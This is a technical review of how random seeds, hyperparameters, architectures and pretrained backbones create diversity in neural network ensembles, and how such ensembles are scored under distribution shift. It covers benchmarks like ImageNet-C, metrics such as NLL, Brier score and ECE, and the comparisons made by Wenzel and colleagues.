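# Random seeds, hyperparameters, architectures and pretrained backbones as sources of ensemble diversity under distribution shift

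## What kinds of ensemble are compared, and how are they scored under shift?

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Ensembles of neural networks are usually more accurate than their members, and their confidence is usually a better guide to whether they are right. These advantages matter most on data unlike the training data, where a single network can be badly wrong and still nearly certain. Averaging only helps if the members make different mistakes. To make their mistakes differ, researchers can retrain the same network from a new random start, change the training settings, change the network's structure, or build on networks that others have trained on other data. Most controlled comparisons of these options use image classifiers, often small ones.

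An image classifier takes a picture and returns one probability for each class it knows. Suppose three networks receive a photograph of a cat and can answer cat, dog or deer. The first returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the second 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the third 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The ensemble's prediction is the average, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its answer is cat, although the second network put dog first. With M members, and fᵢ(x) for the probabilities that member i gives to input x, the rule is

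f̄(x) = (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)) / M

Ensembles usually average their members' predicted probabilities, so one confident member can outweigh a majority. In a choice between cat and dog, one member that gives cat 0.95 will override two that give dog 0.6. An ensemble can instead average the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities in its last step. Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, tried both and found similar error rates, but clearly better probabilities when they averaged probabilities rather than logits.

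### From a new seed to new training data

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, put the possible differences between two members in order of size. Their reference model is ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, trained on the roughly one million labelled photographs of ImageNet, which cover 1,000 classes. The second member can differ from it in five ways:

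- **Seed.** It is another ResNet-50 with the same training recipe. Only the random initial weights and the order of the training images change. An ensemble of such members is a seed ensemble, or "deep ensemble", the usual baseline since 2017.
- **Hyperparameters.** The network is the same but its training settings differ, for example the learning rate (the size of each update), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or dropout (randomly switching off units during training).
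- **Architecture.** A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, learns from the same labelled photographs.
- **Training objective.** SimCLR learns from ImageNet pictures without using their labels, by matching two altered copies of the same picture.
- **Training data.** CLIP learned from a separate, very large collection of images with accompanying text.

The steps overlap. A new architecture often needs its own learning rate and weight decay, and it starts from its own random weights, so a gain credited to architecture may partly come from these smaller changes. CLIP differs from the reference model in its objective as well as its data. Coverage is also uneven, since 51 of the 82 models that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues gathered vary hyperparameters and only two vary the objective alone.

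Most groups cannot afford to train a model like CLIP, so they reuse a pretrained network, called a backbone, for a new task, with or without further training. In a backbone ensemble, the members are built on different backbones and may differ in all five ways at once.

Random seeds and hyperparameters, the two smallest changes, are the easiest to separate. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, arrange the candidate networks in a grid, with hyperparameter settings along one side and random initializations along the other. A seed ensemble is a column, with one setting and many initializations. A row has one initialization and many settings, so it isolates the effect of hyperparameters. An ensemble can also vary both.

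### Shifted test sets

An ordinary, or in-distribution, test set comes from the same source as the training data. Under distribution shift, the test data come from a different source. The later comparisons use four kinds of shifted test set.

The most common kind of shift is synthetic. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather effect and digital artefact to ImageNet's validation images, each at severity 1 to 5. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. Some papers count 19 corruption types because they include four more intended for development work. Models tested on the benchmark are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions. The severity levels let researchers measure how a method degrades step by step,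 but the highest level is of doubtful use. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, includes ImageNet-C but drops severity 5 because the damage often hides the object.

Collecting a new test set by the original procedure gives a milder shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) returned to the original image sources and followed the original labelling instructions to build CIFAR-10.1 (2,000 images) and ImageNetV2 (10,000). Every model they tested did worse on the new images. A Wide ResNet's accuracy fell from 95.9% on CIFAR-10 to 89.7% on CIFAR-10.1, and a 152-layer ResNet's fell from 78.3% on ImageNet to 67.0% on ImageNetV2. They attribute the drops to slightly harder images, since accuracy nearly returns to the original ImageNet level when only the easiest candidates are kept. CIFAR-10.1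 is so small that sampling error alone is about one percentage point either way, so a half-point gap between two ensembles on it is weak evidence by itself that one is better.

CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. To build it, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, shrank 210,000 ImageNet images to CIFAR size and added them to CIFAR-10's 60,000. Of the 90,000 images in the CINIC-10 test split, 20,000 come from CIFAR-10, and half of those are CIFAR-10 training images. A clean test of shift has to leave out the CIFAR-10 images, which can be identified by their file names.

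The last kind of shift is a new domain. ImageNet-R, which *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses alongside ImageNet-C, contains 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Outside images, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, trained weather models on tropical, dry and mild climates and tested them on snowy and polar ones. A single model's accuracy at predicting the type of precipitation fell from 66.7% to 44.5%, and that of an ensemble of ten seeds fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. The models were decision trees, not neural networks, but the result illustrates a general pattern in which the ensemble is more accurate both before and after the shift but loses almost as much accuracy as the single model. A separate question, known as effective robustness, is whether an ensemble's accuracy under shift ever exceeds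 what its in-distribution accuracy would predict.

In all these test sets, the right answer is still one of the classes the model knows. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) separates this case from inputs that belong to none of those classes, such as photographs of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. No answer is correct for such inputs, so one can only check whether the model becomes less confident. Papers call both cases "out-of-distribution", but success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In the same study, temperature scaling, which softens a network's probabilities by a single factor fitted on validation data, gave the most uncertain predictions on house numbers, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew large as corruption increased.

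### Four scores

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the class with the highest predicted probability is correct, so 870 correct out of 1,000 is 87%. Unlike the other three scores, it does not depend on how confident the predictions are.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, averaged over the test set. Lower is better. The three-member ensemble above gave cat a probability of 0.6, so it scores 0.51 if the animal is a cat and 2.30 if it is a deer. The score has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. For example, a prediction that gives the true class a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9.

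The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the truth is 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. For the cat it is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. It cannot exceed 2, which limits how much one very bad prediction can affect the average. Papers define the score in two ways. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, sum over the classes as here, while Ovadia and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, which makes the same predictions on CIFAR-10 look ten times better.

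Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence, the probability it gives its predicted class, with how often its predictions are right. For example, suppose 60 of 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 48 of those are right (80%), a gap of 0.10. The other 40 have confidence 0.6 and 26 are right (65%), a gap of 0.05. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends somewhat on how one groups the predictions.

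A model can also reach an ECE of zero without distinguishing between images, for example by giving every class a probability of 0.1 on every image in a test set with ten equally common classes. NLL and the Brier score avoid this problem because both reach their best value only for a perfect prediction. However, they mix accuracy and calibration, so an ensemble can improve its NLL just by being right more often. A claim that some kind of diversity improves calibration therefore needs ECE or a similar metric, reported alongside accuracy.

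### Measuring how much members differ

The simplest measure of diversity is predictive disagreement, the share of inputs on which two members predict different classes. Weak networks disagree more because there are more ways to be wrong than right, so Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, divide disagreement by the error rate. For larger ensembles, Zaidi and colleagues average disagreement over all pairs of members and divide by the average error.

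Error inconsistency, the measure that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues use, is the share of inputs on which exactly one of two members is right. Suppose two members are each 90% accurate. Both are right on 86% of images, one alone is right on 8%, and both are wrong on 6%, including 2% where they choose different wrong classes. Error inconsistency is 8%. Raw disagreement is 10%, and dividing by the 10% error rate gives 1.0. (The maximum is 2, when the two never fail on the same image.)

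A two-member ensemble has the most to gain on the 8%, but it gains only if the member that is right is also the more confident one. Raw disagreement requires no labels, so one can measure it on new data during deployment, while error inconsistency and normalized disagreement both require the true answers.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

At least four things besides how the members differ can make one kind of ensemble do better than another, so a better result alone doesn't show that this difference is the cause.

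The most obvious difference between ensembles is the number of members. Ovadia and colleagues saw gains on CIFAR-10 up to 50 members, though five gave most of the benefit. Comparing a ten-member ensemble with a three-member one is therefore a serious mismatch, but the difference between 50 and 30 members probably isn't serious.

Comparisons also need to account for the members' average accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a large version of CLIP, at 85.1% on ImageNet, with a conventional network at 77.6%. The pair reached 85.7%, a gain of about eight points over the weaker member but only 0.6 over the stronger. For their main analysis, they therefore used only models between 74% and 78%, after adjusting every model's confidence with temperature scaling. Abe and colleagues also matched members by accuracy when building their mixed ensembles, sorting existing networks into accuracy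 bins and drawing four members at random from one bin. Such matching shows what diversity contributes. Unmatched results are also useful to someone who wants the best possible ensemble, since they may prefer to mix strong and weak members.

Ensembles of the same size can require training very different numbers of networks, which is easy to overlook. Hyperparameter and architecture ensembles are usually chosen from a large pool by greedy selection, which starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the network that most improves its validation score. Wenzel and colleagues ran 100 trials of random search to build ensembles of four, and Zaidi and colleagues trained 200 to 400 networks to pick ten. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, training 200 networks took Zaidi and colleagues about 600 GPU hours, whereas ten seeds of an off-the-shelf architecture would take about 30. Picking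 the best ten of 200 is also an advantage in itself, even if all 200 differ only in their seed. The right control therefore gives the seed ensemble an equally large pool and the same selection procedure, and Zaidi and colleagues ran this control.

The data used for selection also matters a great deal under shift. An ensemble selected for its score on blurred and noisy images will probably do better on such images than one selected on clean images, whatever its members are. In their tests on corrupted images, Zaidi and colleagues selected on four corruption types and tested on the 15 others, as the benchmark's designers recommend. The two sets don't overlap, but some of their corruptions are similar, such as speckle noise in the first and Gaussian and shot noise in the second. They also made a separate selection for each severity, which requires knowing in advance how severe the shift will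 be. Some of their seed baselines also benefited from shifted data, because their architecture came from a search scored on the shifted validation images. Other baselines used published architectures without this advantage, so a win over them combines the effect of architecture with the effect of selecting on images similar to the test images.

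## Why do networks that differ only in their random seed help each other?

Two networks that differ only in their random seed usually reach almost the same accuracy, but they misclassify partly different sets of images. Averaging their predictions cancels only errors that the networks don't share, and not all of those. For the Brier score, a short derivation gives the exact gain from averaging.

### What averaging gains

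For one input x with true answer y, member i's Brier score is ‖fᵢ − y‖², the squared length of its error. That error has two parts, the member's deviation from the ensemble and the ensemble's own error:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring this gives the squared length of each part plus a cross term, 2(fᵢ − f̄)·(f̄ − y). The deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes when one averages over the members. What remains is

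average member score − ensemble score = (1/M) Σ ‖fᵢ − f̄‖²

The right-hand side is the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the classes. Abe and colleagues use this identity to ask what ensemble diversity measures. (Their main text prints it with the sign reversed, which would make the ensemble worse than its average member.)

Suppose an ensemble has three members, and on a two-class problem they give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The Brier score is then 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the true class, so the members score 0.02, 0.32 and 0.98, an average of 0.44. The ensemble averages their probabilities to 0.6 and scores 0.32. The variance of the members' probabilities, summed over both classes, is 2 × (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.12, which equals the difference between the members' average score and the ensemble's score.

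In this example the ensemble does much worse than its best member. The identity guarantees only an improvement over the average member, but this is still useful because nobody knows in advance which member will be best on a given image. The identity also holds for every input, familiar or shifted. The variance does not depend on the true answer y, so one can compute the gain on new data without labels, though not the score.

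Averaging also never makes NLL worse than the members' average, and in the example it lowers NLL from 0.61 to 0.51. Accuracy can fall below the members' average, because one confident member can outweigh the rest.

Ensembling isn't guaranteed to improve ECE either, because averaging lowers confidence whether or not the members were too confident. Abe and colleagues measure uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and show that the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds the members' average by the same variance. In the example, the members' average uncertainty is 0.36 and the ensemble's is 0.48. This corrects for overconfidence in the members, but it can make an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident.

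### How shared errors limit the gain

The gain depends on how similar the members' errors are. Suppose that each member's error in the probability of some class averages zero over the test set and has variance s², and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. If r is 1 the members make identical errors, and if r is 0 their errors are unrelated. The variance of the average of M such errors is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

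(M s² + M(M − 1) r s²) / M² = s² (r + (1 − r)/M)

With four members, r = 0.8 leaves 0.85 of the variance and r = 0.4 leaves 0.55. Adding members shrinks only the second term, (1 − r)/M, so with r = 0.8 at least 0.8 of the variance always remains. Four members with r = 0.4 therefore reduce variance more than any number with r = 0.8.

Averaging removes s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/M), which is the same variance between members that appears in the Brier identity. However many members there are, averaging cannot remove r s², which comes from the errors they all share. If every member classifies a truck in fog as a ship with the same probabilities, the variance between members on that image is zero and the ensemble gets the same score as each member. Members with different hyperparameters, architectures or pretraining might share fewer errors, which is the reason to vary more than the seed.

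However, a change that lowers r can also make the members worse. In the four-member example, lowering r from 0.8 to 0.4 helps only if s² rises by less than about 55%, because 0.85/0.55 is about 1.55. Leo Breiman also bounded the error of random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, using the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them.

### Why a new seed is enough to get a different network

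Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the seed ensemble as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights and are harder to train. They recommended five networks and found that giving each a new seed made them different enough. Bagging, which is common in tree ensembles and trains each member on a random resample of the training set, made their networks worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network learns from less data.

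A neural network's training loss has many low points, and the random seed decides which of them training reaches. The seed has little effect on a linear classifier, because its loss has a single lowest point and every run ends up there. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeatedly trained a regularized linear model on CIFAR-10 and found that its accuracy varied across runs with a standard deviation below 0.01 percentage points.

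These low points may not be different classifiers, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes a network's weights but not its predictions. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions as well as weights. On CIFAR-10 they used two small convolutional networks, with accuracies of 64% and 71%, and a 20-layer ResNet at 90%. Snapshots from one training run were similar in both weights and predictions. Networks from separate runs had nearly orthogonal weights, and their predictions disagreed much more. When the predictions from three runs were plotted in two dimensions, each run's snapshots formed a separate cluster.

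They also tried to get diversity with less computation by altering a single trained network. They applied dropout, took random steps in weight space, or added noise fitted to the weights from the last part of training. The altered networks could have very different weights from the original, but their predictions stayed similar. Networks trained separately from different seeds combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of these methods, and their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

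Two trained networks can be connected by a path of low loss and still make different predictions. The loss is high in the middle of a straight line between their weights, but earlier work had found a curved path along which it stays low. Fort and colleagues built such a path for their 71% network and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along it while the predictions changed. Many networks can therefore be equally good but make different predictions, and two seeds give two samples from this large set.

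In these experiments, initial weights and data order both added diversity. Initial weights had the larger effect, and data order mattered more at high learning rates than at low ones. Other groups have ranked the two differently, but the disagreement may not matter much in practice because training amplifies almost any small difference. Fort and colleagues got different predictions on a GPU even when the initial weights and batches were identical. Jordan also reproduced Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of the initial weights can produce the full difference between runs, though the result depended on the length of training.

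### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds differ so little in true accuracy that choosing one by its test score is almost pure luck. This leaves little reason to pick the best seed instead of averaging several. Jordan trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test set in half and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. After correcting for the limited size of the test set, Jordan estimated that the runs' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

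The runs differ in which images they get wrong. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one CIFAR-10 test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would be expected to get both right, and almost exactly that share did (21.83%). The same held for nearly all pairs of images. Among the images that some runs get right and others get wrong, each run misses a different selection, but these differences even out over 10,000 images, so all runs have nearly the same accuracy.

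This does not mean that two seeds make unrelated errors. Some images are hard for every seed, and Jordan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters:

- Score each image 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. With an error rate of 5.58%, this record has variance 0.0558 × 0.9442 = 0.053.
- If errors on different images are independent, the variance of a run's accuracy is the average variance per image divided by 10,000. Under that assumption Jordan calculated a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The average variance per image is therefore 10,000 × 0.00145² = 0.021. This is the part that changes from seed to seed.
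- The remaining 0.032 reflects images that are consistently hard or consistently easy. The correlation between two seeds' errors is 0.032/0.053, or about 0.6.

With r = 0.6, averaging four seeds leaves 70% of the variance, and adding more seeds can't reduce it below 60%. This estimate is rough because it is based on whether each answer is right or wrong, while an ensemble averages probabilities.

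Another of Jordan's experiments compared two sets of networks that had the same mean accuracy but varied by different amounts between runs. Training without data augmentation (the random flips, shifts and cut-outs normally applied to training images) lowered mean accuracy to about 87.5%, as did removing 80% of the training images. The variance in accuracy between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with less data. A large ensemble of the networks trained without augmentation reached 91.2%, against 89.8% for those trained on less data. This fits the theory, because members of equal accuracy gained more from ensembling when the runs differed more. However, the better ensemble was still less accurate than a single network trained normally, so creating diversity by damaging the members is a poor idea.

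### Seeds on shifted data

Training data constrain a network's behaviour more on images similar to the training set than on other images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. They illustrate this with an epidemic model. Many combinations of transmission rate and length of infection produce the same early growth in cases, so two combinations can fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The combination returned by the fitting procedure depends on where the procedure starts.

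D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds, and all scored close to 75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 points. They also ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that an ordinary test set does not cover, such as performance on corrupted images. In every application they studied, including image classification, medical imaging and language, models with near-equal ordinary scores behaved differently on these tests.

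Their theoretical example shows how this could help an ensemble. For a simple network with random first-layer weights, they constructed a small shift aimed at one particular set of weights. The shift roughly tripled that network's error but hardly affected a network with independently drawn weights, so an ensemble would contain many unaffected members. But fog or a new camera isn't aimed at one set of weights and can harm all the members at once, especially if they all learned the same misleading cue from the same training images.

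Jordan measured how far seeds diverge on real shifts, using 1,000 copies of an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet's own distribution, 0.071 on ImageNetV2 and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Among 50 runs, we would expect some pair to differ by more than a point on the drawings. Jordan does not explain the increase. Ordinary validation images are unlikely to identify the seeds that do better under shift, because the runs are nearly equal on such images, but averaging avoids having to choose.

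The benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues did much to make seed ensembles the standard method under shift. They compared ensembles of ten networks trained from different seeds with single networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and several approximate Bayesian methods. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time and averages the predictions from many passes through one network. The image tests used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, with 16 types of corruption at five severities. The table gives the medians over all 80 combinations, and lower is better throughout.

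| Test images | Score | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Brier | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| | NLL | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.771 | 0.653 |
| | ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | Brier | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| | NLL | 2.912 | 2.837 | 3.046 | 2.446 |
| | ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |

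(Despite the formula in the paper, these Brier scores must be sums over the classes, because CIFAR-10 scores above 0.2 would otherwise be impossible.)

The ensemble has the best Brier score and NLL on both datasets. Its median ECE on CIFAR-10 is slightly worse than dropout's, but it does better as corruption increases. At the 75th percentile, its ECE is 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout and 0.288 for a single network. Ten networks use more computing power than one, but that does not seem to fully explain the ensemble's advantage. Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters, and these were no more accurate or better calibrated than the ordinary ones under medium and heavy corruption. A network with twice the filters is still far smaller than ten networks, so this control can't rule out that a larger single model would match the ensemble.

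The results outside image classification were less uniform. In predicting clicks on online adverts with some input categories randomly replaced, the ensemble improved the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.366, but its ECE was 0.100, slightly worse than the single network's 0.097. This can happen because the variance identity guarantees a gain in the Brier score but not in calibration. A Bayesian method beat the ensemble on handwritten digits under heavy shift, but it was hard to train on larger problems.

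The Brier scores also suggest how much error the seeds share. If the single network is typical of the ensemble's members, the ratio of a ten-seed ensemble's score to the single network's score is about r + (1 − r)/10, where r is the correlation between members' errors. On CIFAR-10 the ratio of the medians is 0.299/0.425 = 0.70, which gives r of about 0.67. On ImageNet the ratio is 0.91, which gives r of about 0.90. When r is 0.90, ten seeds remove 9% of the Brier score and an unlimited number would remove only 10%. These values are approximate because each median comes from its own ranking of the 80 combinations.

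The shared part of the error also seems to grow as images get worse, at least on CIFAR-10. From the 25th to the 75th percentile of the CIFAR-10 scores, the ensemble's advantage in Brier score grows from 0.078 to 0.175, so its members' predictions spread out more under heavier corruption. But the advantage shrinks from 32% to 23% of the single network's score, and the implied r rises from about 0.64 to 0.74. On ImageNet, r stays near 0.90 throughout.

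More recent networks can gain very little from extra seeds. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) took pretrained image networks and trained them to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. For each of six architectures, they averaged the predictions of three networks trained with different seeds. They scored the results by average precision, which is 1 when the network ranks every pneumonia case above every healthy one. The 618 test images are mildly shifted from the training images, since a simple classifier could partly tell the two sets apart.

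Ensembling changed average precision by between −0.001 and +0.014. The weakest networks gained most. ResNet-18 rose from 0.931 to 0.945, while a vision transformer gained only 0.003 from 0.983. Each ensemble had only three members, and scores close to 1 leave little room for improvement. The members of each ensemble also started from the same pretrained weights, so different seeds introduced less variation than they would in networks trained from scratch.

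## Does varying hyperparameters beat varying seeds?

On ordinary test images, an ensemble that varies both hyperparameters and seeds usually does better than one that varies only seeds, though often not by much. On shifted images, there is little sign of an advantage. Most of the evidence comes from a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues, which compared the two approaches on small image datasets.

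The members of a hyper-deep ensemble are chosen from a grid of candidate networks. Each column is a seed ensemble, and each row varies only the hyperparameters. Members can come from anywhere in the grid, so they can also all come from a single column or a single row.

The experiments varied only hyperparameters that control regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. For small networks, these were the dropout rate and the strength of weight decay. For larger ones, they were six weight-decay strengths, one for each block of layers, and label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the right answer. The results may not carry over to other hyperparameters, such as the learning rate.

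### Building a hyper-deep ensemble

For an ensemble of five small networks, the procedure has four steps:

1. **Random search.** Train 50 networks, each with randomly drawn hyperparameters.
2. **First selection.** Use greedy selection to choose up to five networks that work well together.
3. **Retraining.** Train each chosen setting from five initializations, which gives a block of up to 25 networks.
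4. **Second selection.** Use greedy selection again to choose the final ensemble from the block.

The search has already trained one network for each chosen setting, so the third step adds at most 20 networks, for a total of at most 70. The seed ensemble takes the best single setting from the same search and trains four more networks with it, for a total of 54. A row needs no training beyond the search, which anyone tuning hyperparameters would run anyway. For the larger networks, the search covers 100 settings and each ensemble has four members, so the hyper-deep ensemble requires training up to 112 networks and the seed ensemble 103.

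Greedy selection comes from a 2004 paper by Caruana and colleagues, *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*. Suppose a search has produced three networks, which give the true classes of two validation images these probabilities:

| Network | First image | Second image | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.511 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.539 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.570 |

Greedy selection takes A first. Averaging A with B would raise the NLL to 0.525, because B is weak on the same image as A. Averaging A with C lowers it to 0.471, so the procedure adds C even though C has the worst score of the three. The procedure can choose a network more than once, which gives that network more weight. The third choice is A again, which lowers the NLL slightly, to 0.469. Selection stops when no addition lowers the NLL or when the ensemble has enough distinct networks.

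This rule can't fill the ensemble with copies of one network, because adding a second copy of the only member leaves the average unchanged and so doesn't improve the score. A conference reviewer of the paper by Wenzel and colleagues had asked whether it could.

Wenzel and colleagues also built ensembles from the five networks with the best individual scores. Greedy selection produced more accurate ensembles than this did, as one would expect if the best networks tend to make similar mistakes.

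### Results on ordinary test images

The only comparison of all three kinds of ensemble uses two very small networks: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no special structure for images, and LeNet, an early convolutional network. Each ensemble has three members. The datasets are CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

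| Dataset and network | Score | Seeds only | Hyperparameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MLP | NLL | 2.969 | 2.943 | 2.953 |
| | Accuracy | 28.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | NLL | 2.334 | 2.259 | 2.211 |
| | Accuracy | 42.1% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | NLL | 0.319 | 0.312 | 0.310 |
| | Accuracy | 88.9% | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | NLL | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.216 |
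| | Accuracy | 92.0% | 92.4% | 92.6% |

Varying only hyperparameters beats varying only seeds in seven of the eight rows, and varying both is best in seven. Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between repeats. But that variation comes largely from the random search, which all three ensembles share, so it is better to compare the ensembles within each search.

Wenzel and colleagues tested the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences favour one side more than chance would. The hyper-deep ensemble's advantage over seeds alone was very clear for NLL (p = 0.00001 with three members) and for accuracy (p = 0.00002). With five members, the p-value for NLL matches what the usual large-sample version of the test gives when all 24 pairs favour the same side, so the hyper-deep ensemble seems to have won every time. The evidence for an advantage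 over hyperparameters alone is weaker, with p = 0.07 for NLL at three members and 0.009 at five. They did not test hyperparameters alone against seeds alone.

They found that varying hyperparameters as well as seeds did not significantly improve expected calibration error (ECE) over varying seeds alone (p = 0.25 with three members and 0.33 with five). They note that ECE is a noisier measure, though more varied members can also make an ensemble underconfident.

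Wenzel and colleagues compared an ensemble of four seeds with a four-member hyper-deep ensemble on two larger networks, a 20-layer ResNet and Wide ResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the usual width. Each cell below gives the seed ensemble's score, then the hyper-deep ensemble's. Disagreement is relative to the error rate.

| Dataset and network | NLL | Accuracy | ECE | Disagreement |
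|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 0.971 → 0.925 | 72.6% → 74.2% | 0.059 → 0.049 | 1.18 → 1.32 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.661 → 0.652 | 82.6% → 82.8% | 0.022 → 0.019 | 0.96 → 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.193 → 0.192 | 93.7% → 94.0% | 0.010 → 0.012 | 1.39 → 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.125 → 0.115 | 96.2% → 96.5% | 0.007 → 0.007 | 0.87 → 1.07 |

The hyper-deep ensemble beats the seed-only ensemble on NLL and accuracy in every comparison, but most of the improvement over a single model comes from ensembling itself. On CIFAR-100, a single ResNet-20 has an NLL of 1.178. Ensembling four seeds lowers it by 0.207, and varying the hyperparameters as well lowers it by another 0.046. For the Wide ResNet, the corresponding reductions are 0.150 and 0.009. One reviewer of Wenzel and colleagues' paper called the improvement marginal, and another found the methods' scores quite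 close.

Members of the hyper-deep ensembles always disagree more, but the size of the increase predicts the gain poorly. On CIFAR-100, disagreement rises by 12% for ResNet-20 and 14% for the Wide ResNet, while NLL falls by about 5% and 1%, respectively.

An ensemble with a single initialization can match or beat one with several, probably because fixing the initialization removes little diversity. Training amplifies tiny differences, so a change in weight decay should be enough to send a network to a different minimum of the loss, much as a new seed would. An ensemble that varies only hyperparameters would then have most of the diversity of one that varies only seeds, plus whatever the different settings add.

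*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also found that, in ensembles of 300-million-parameter language models, varying either initialization or data order alone gave most of the benefit of varying both. Varying data order helped more. The paper did not explore other sources of randomness in depth, so it is unclear whether varying hyperparameters would add anything for such models.

### How fair is the comparison?

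Both kinds of ensemble draw on the same random search, which rules out the simplest objection, that one was better tuned. But the seed ensemble uses only the best setting and discards the other 49 or 99, so the hyper-deep ensemble's advantage has at least three possible explanations besides the diversity of its settings.

First, the hyper-deep ensemble selects its members from up to 25 networks, while the seed ensemble uses whatever its new seeds produce. A stricter control, which Wenzel and colleagues do not report, would train 25 seeds of the best setting and choose five of them greedily. Selecting among seeds would probably change little, at least on CIFAR-10, where seeds have almost identical true accuracy, though they could differ in how well they complement each other.

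The second is luck in the hyperparameter search. If the best setting found is poor, every member of the seed ensemble uses it, while an ensemble with several settings depends less on any one of them. This may matter for LeNet on CIFAR-100, where the hyper-deep ensemble had its largest advantage among the small networks. The best single network from random search averaged 39.5% accuracy there, while a more sophisticated search with the same number of trials reached 42.0%, so random search seems to have missed good settings fairly often.

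The third is that the best setting for one network may not be the best for an ensemble. Weaker regularization can make each member slightly worse but more different from the others. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, measured how much this matters. They built seed ensembles whose members all share one weight decay, and chose its value either by the average score of single networks or by the score of the whole ensemble. They did this for four tasks:

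| Task and members | Error | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10), 4 | 4.09% → 4.12% | 0.129 → 0.127 | 0.009 → 0.006 |
| Molecules (NCI1), 4 | 19.22% → 18.47% | 0.443 → 0.435 | 0.034 → 0.034 |
| Forest cover (Covertype), 8 | 3.31% → 3.16% | 0.084 → 0.083 | 0.001 → 0.004 |
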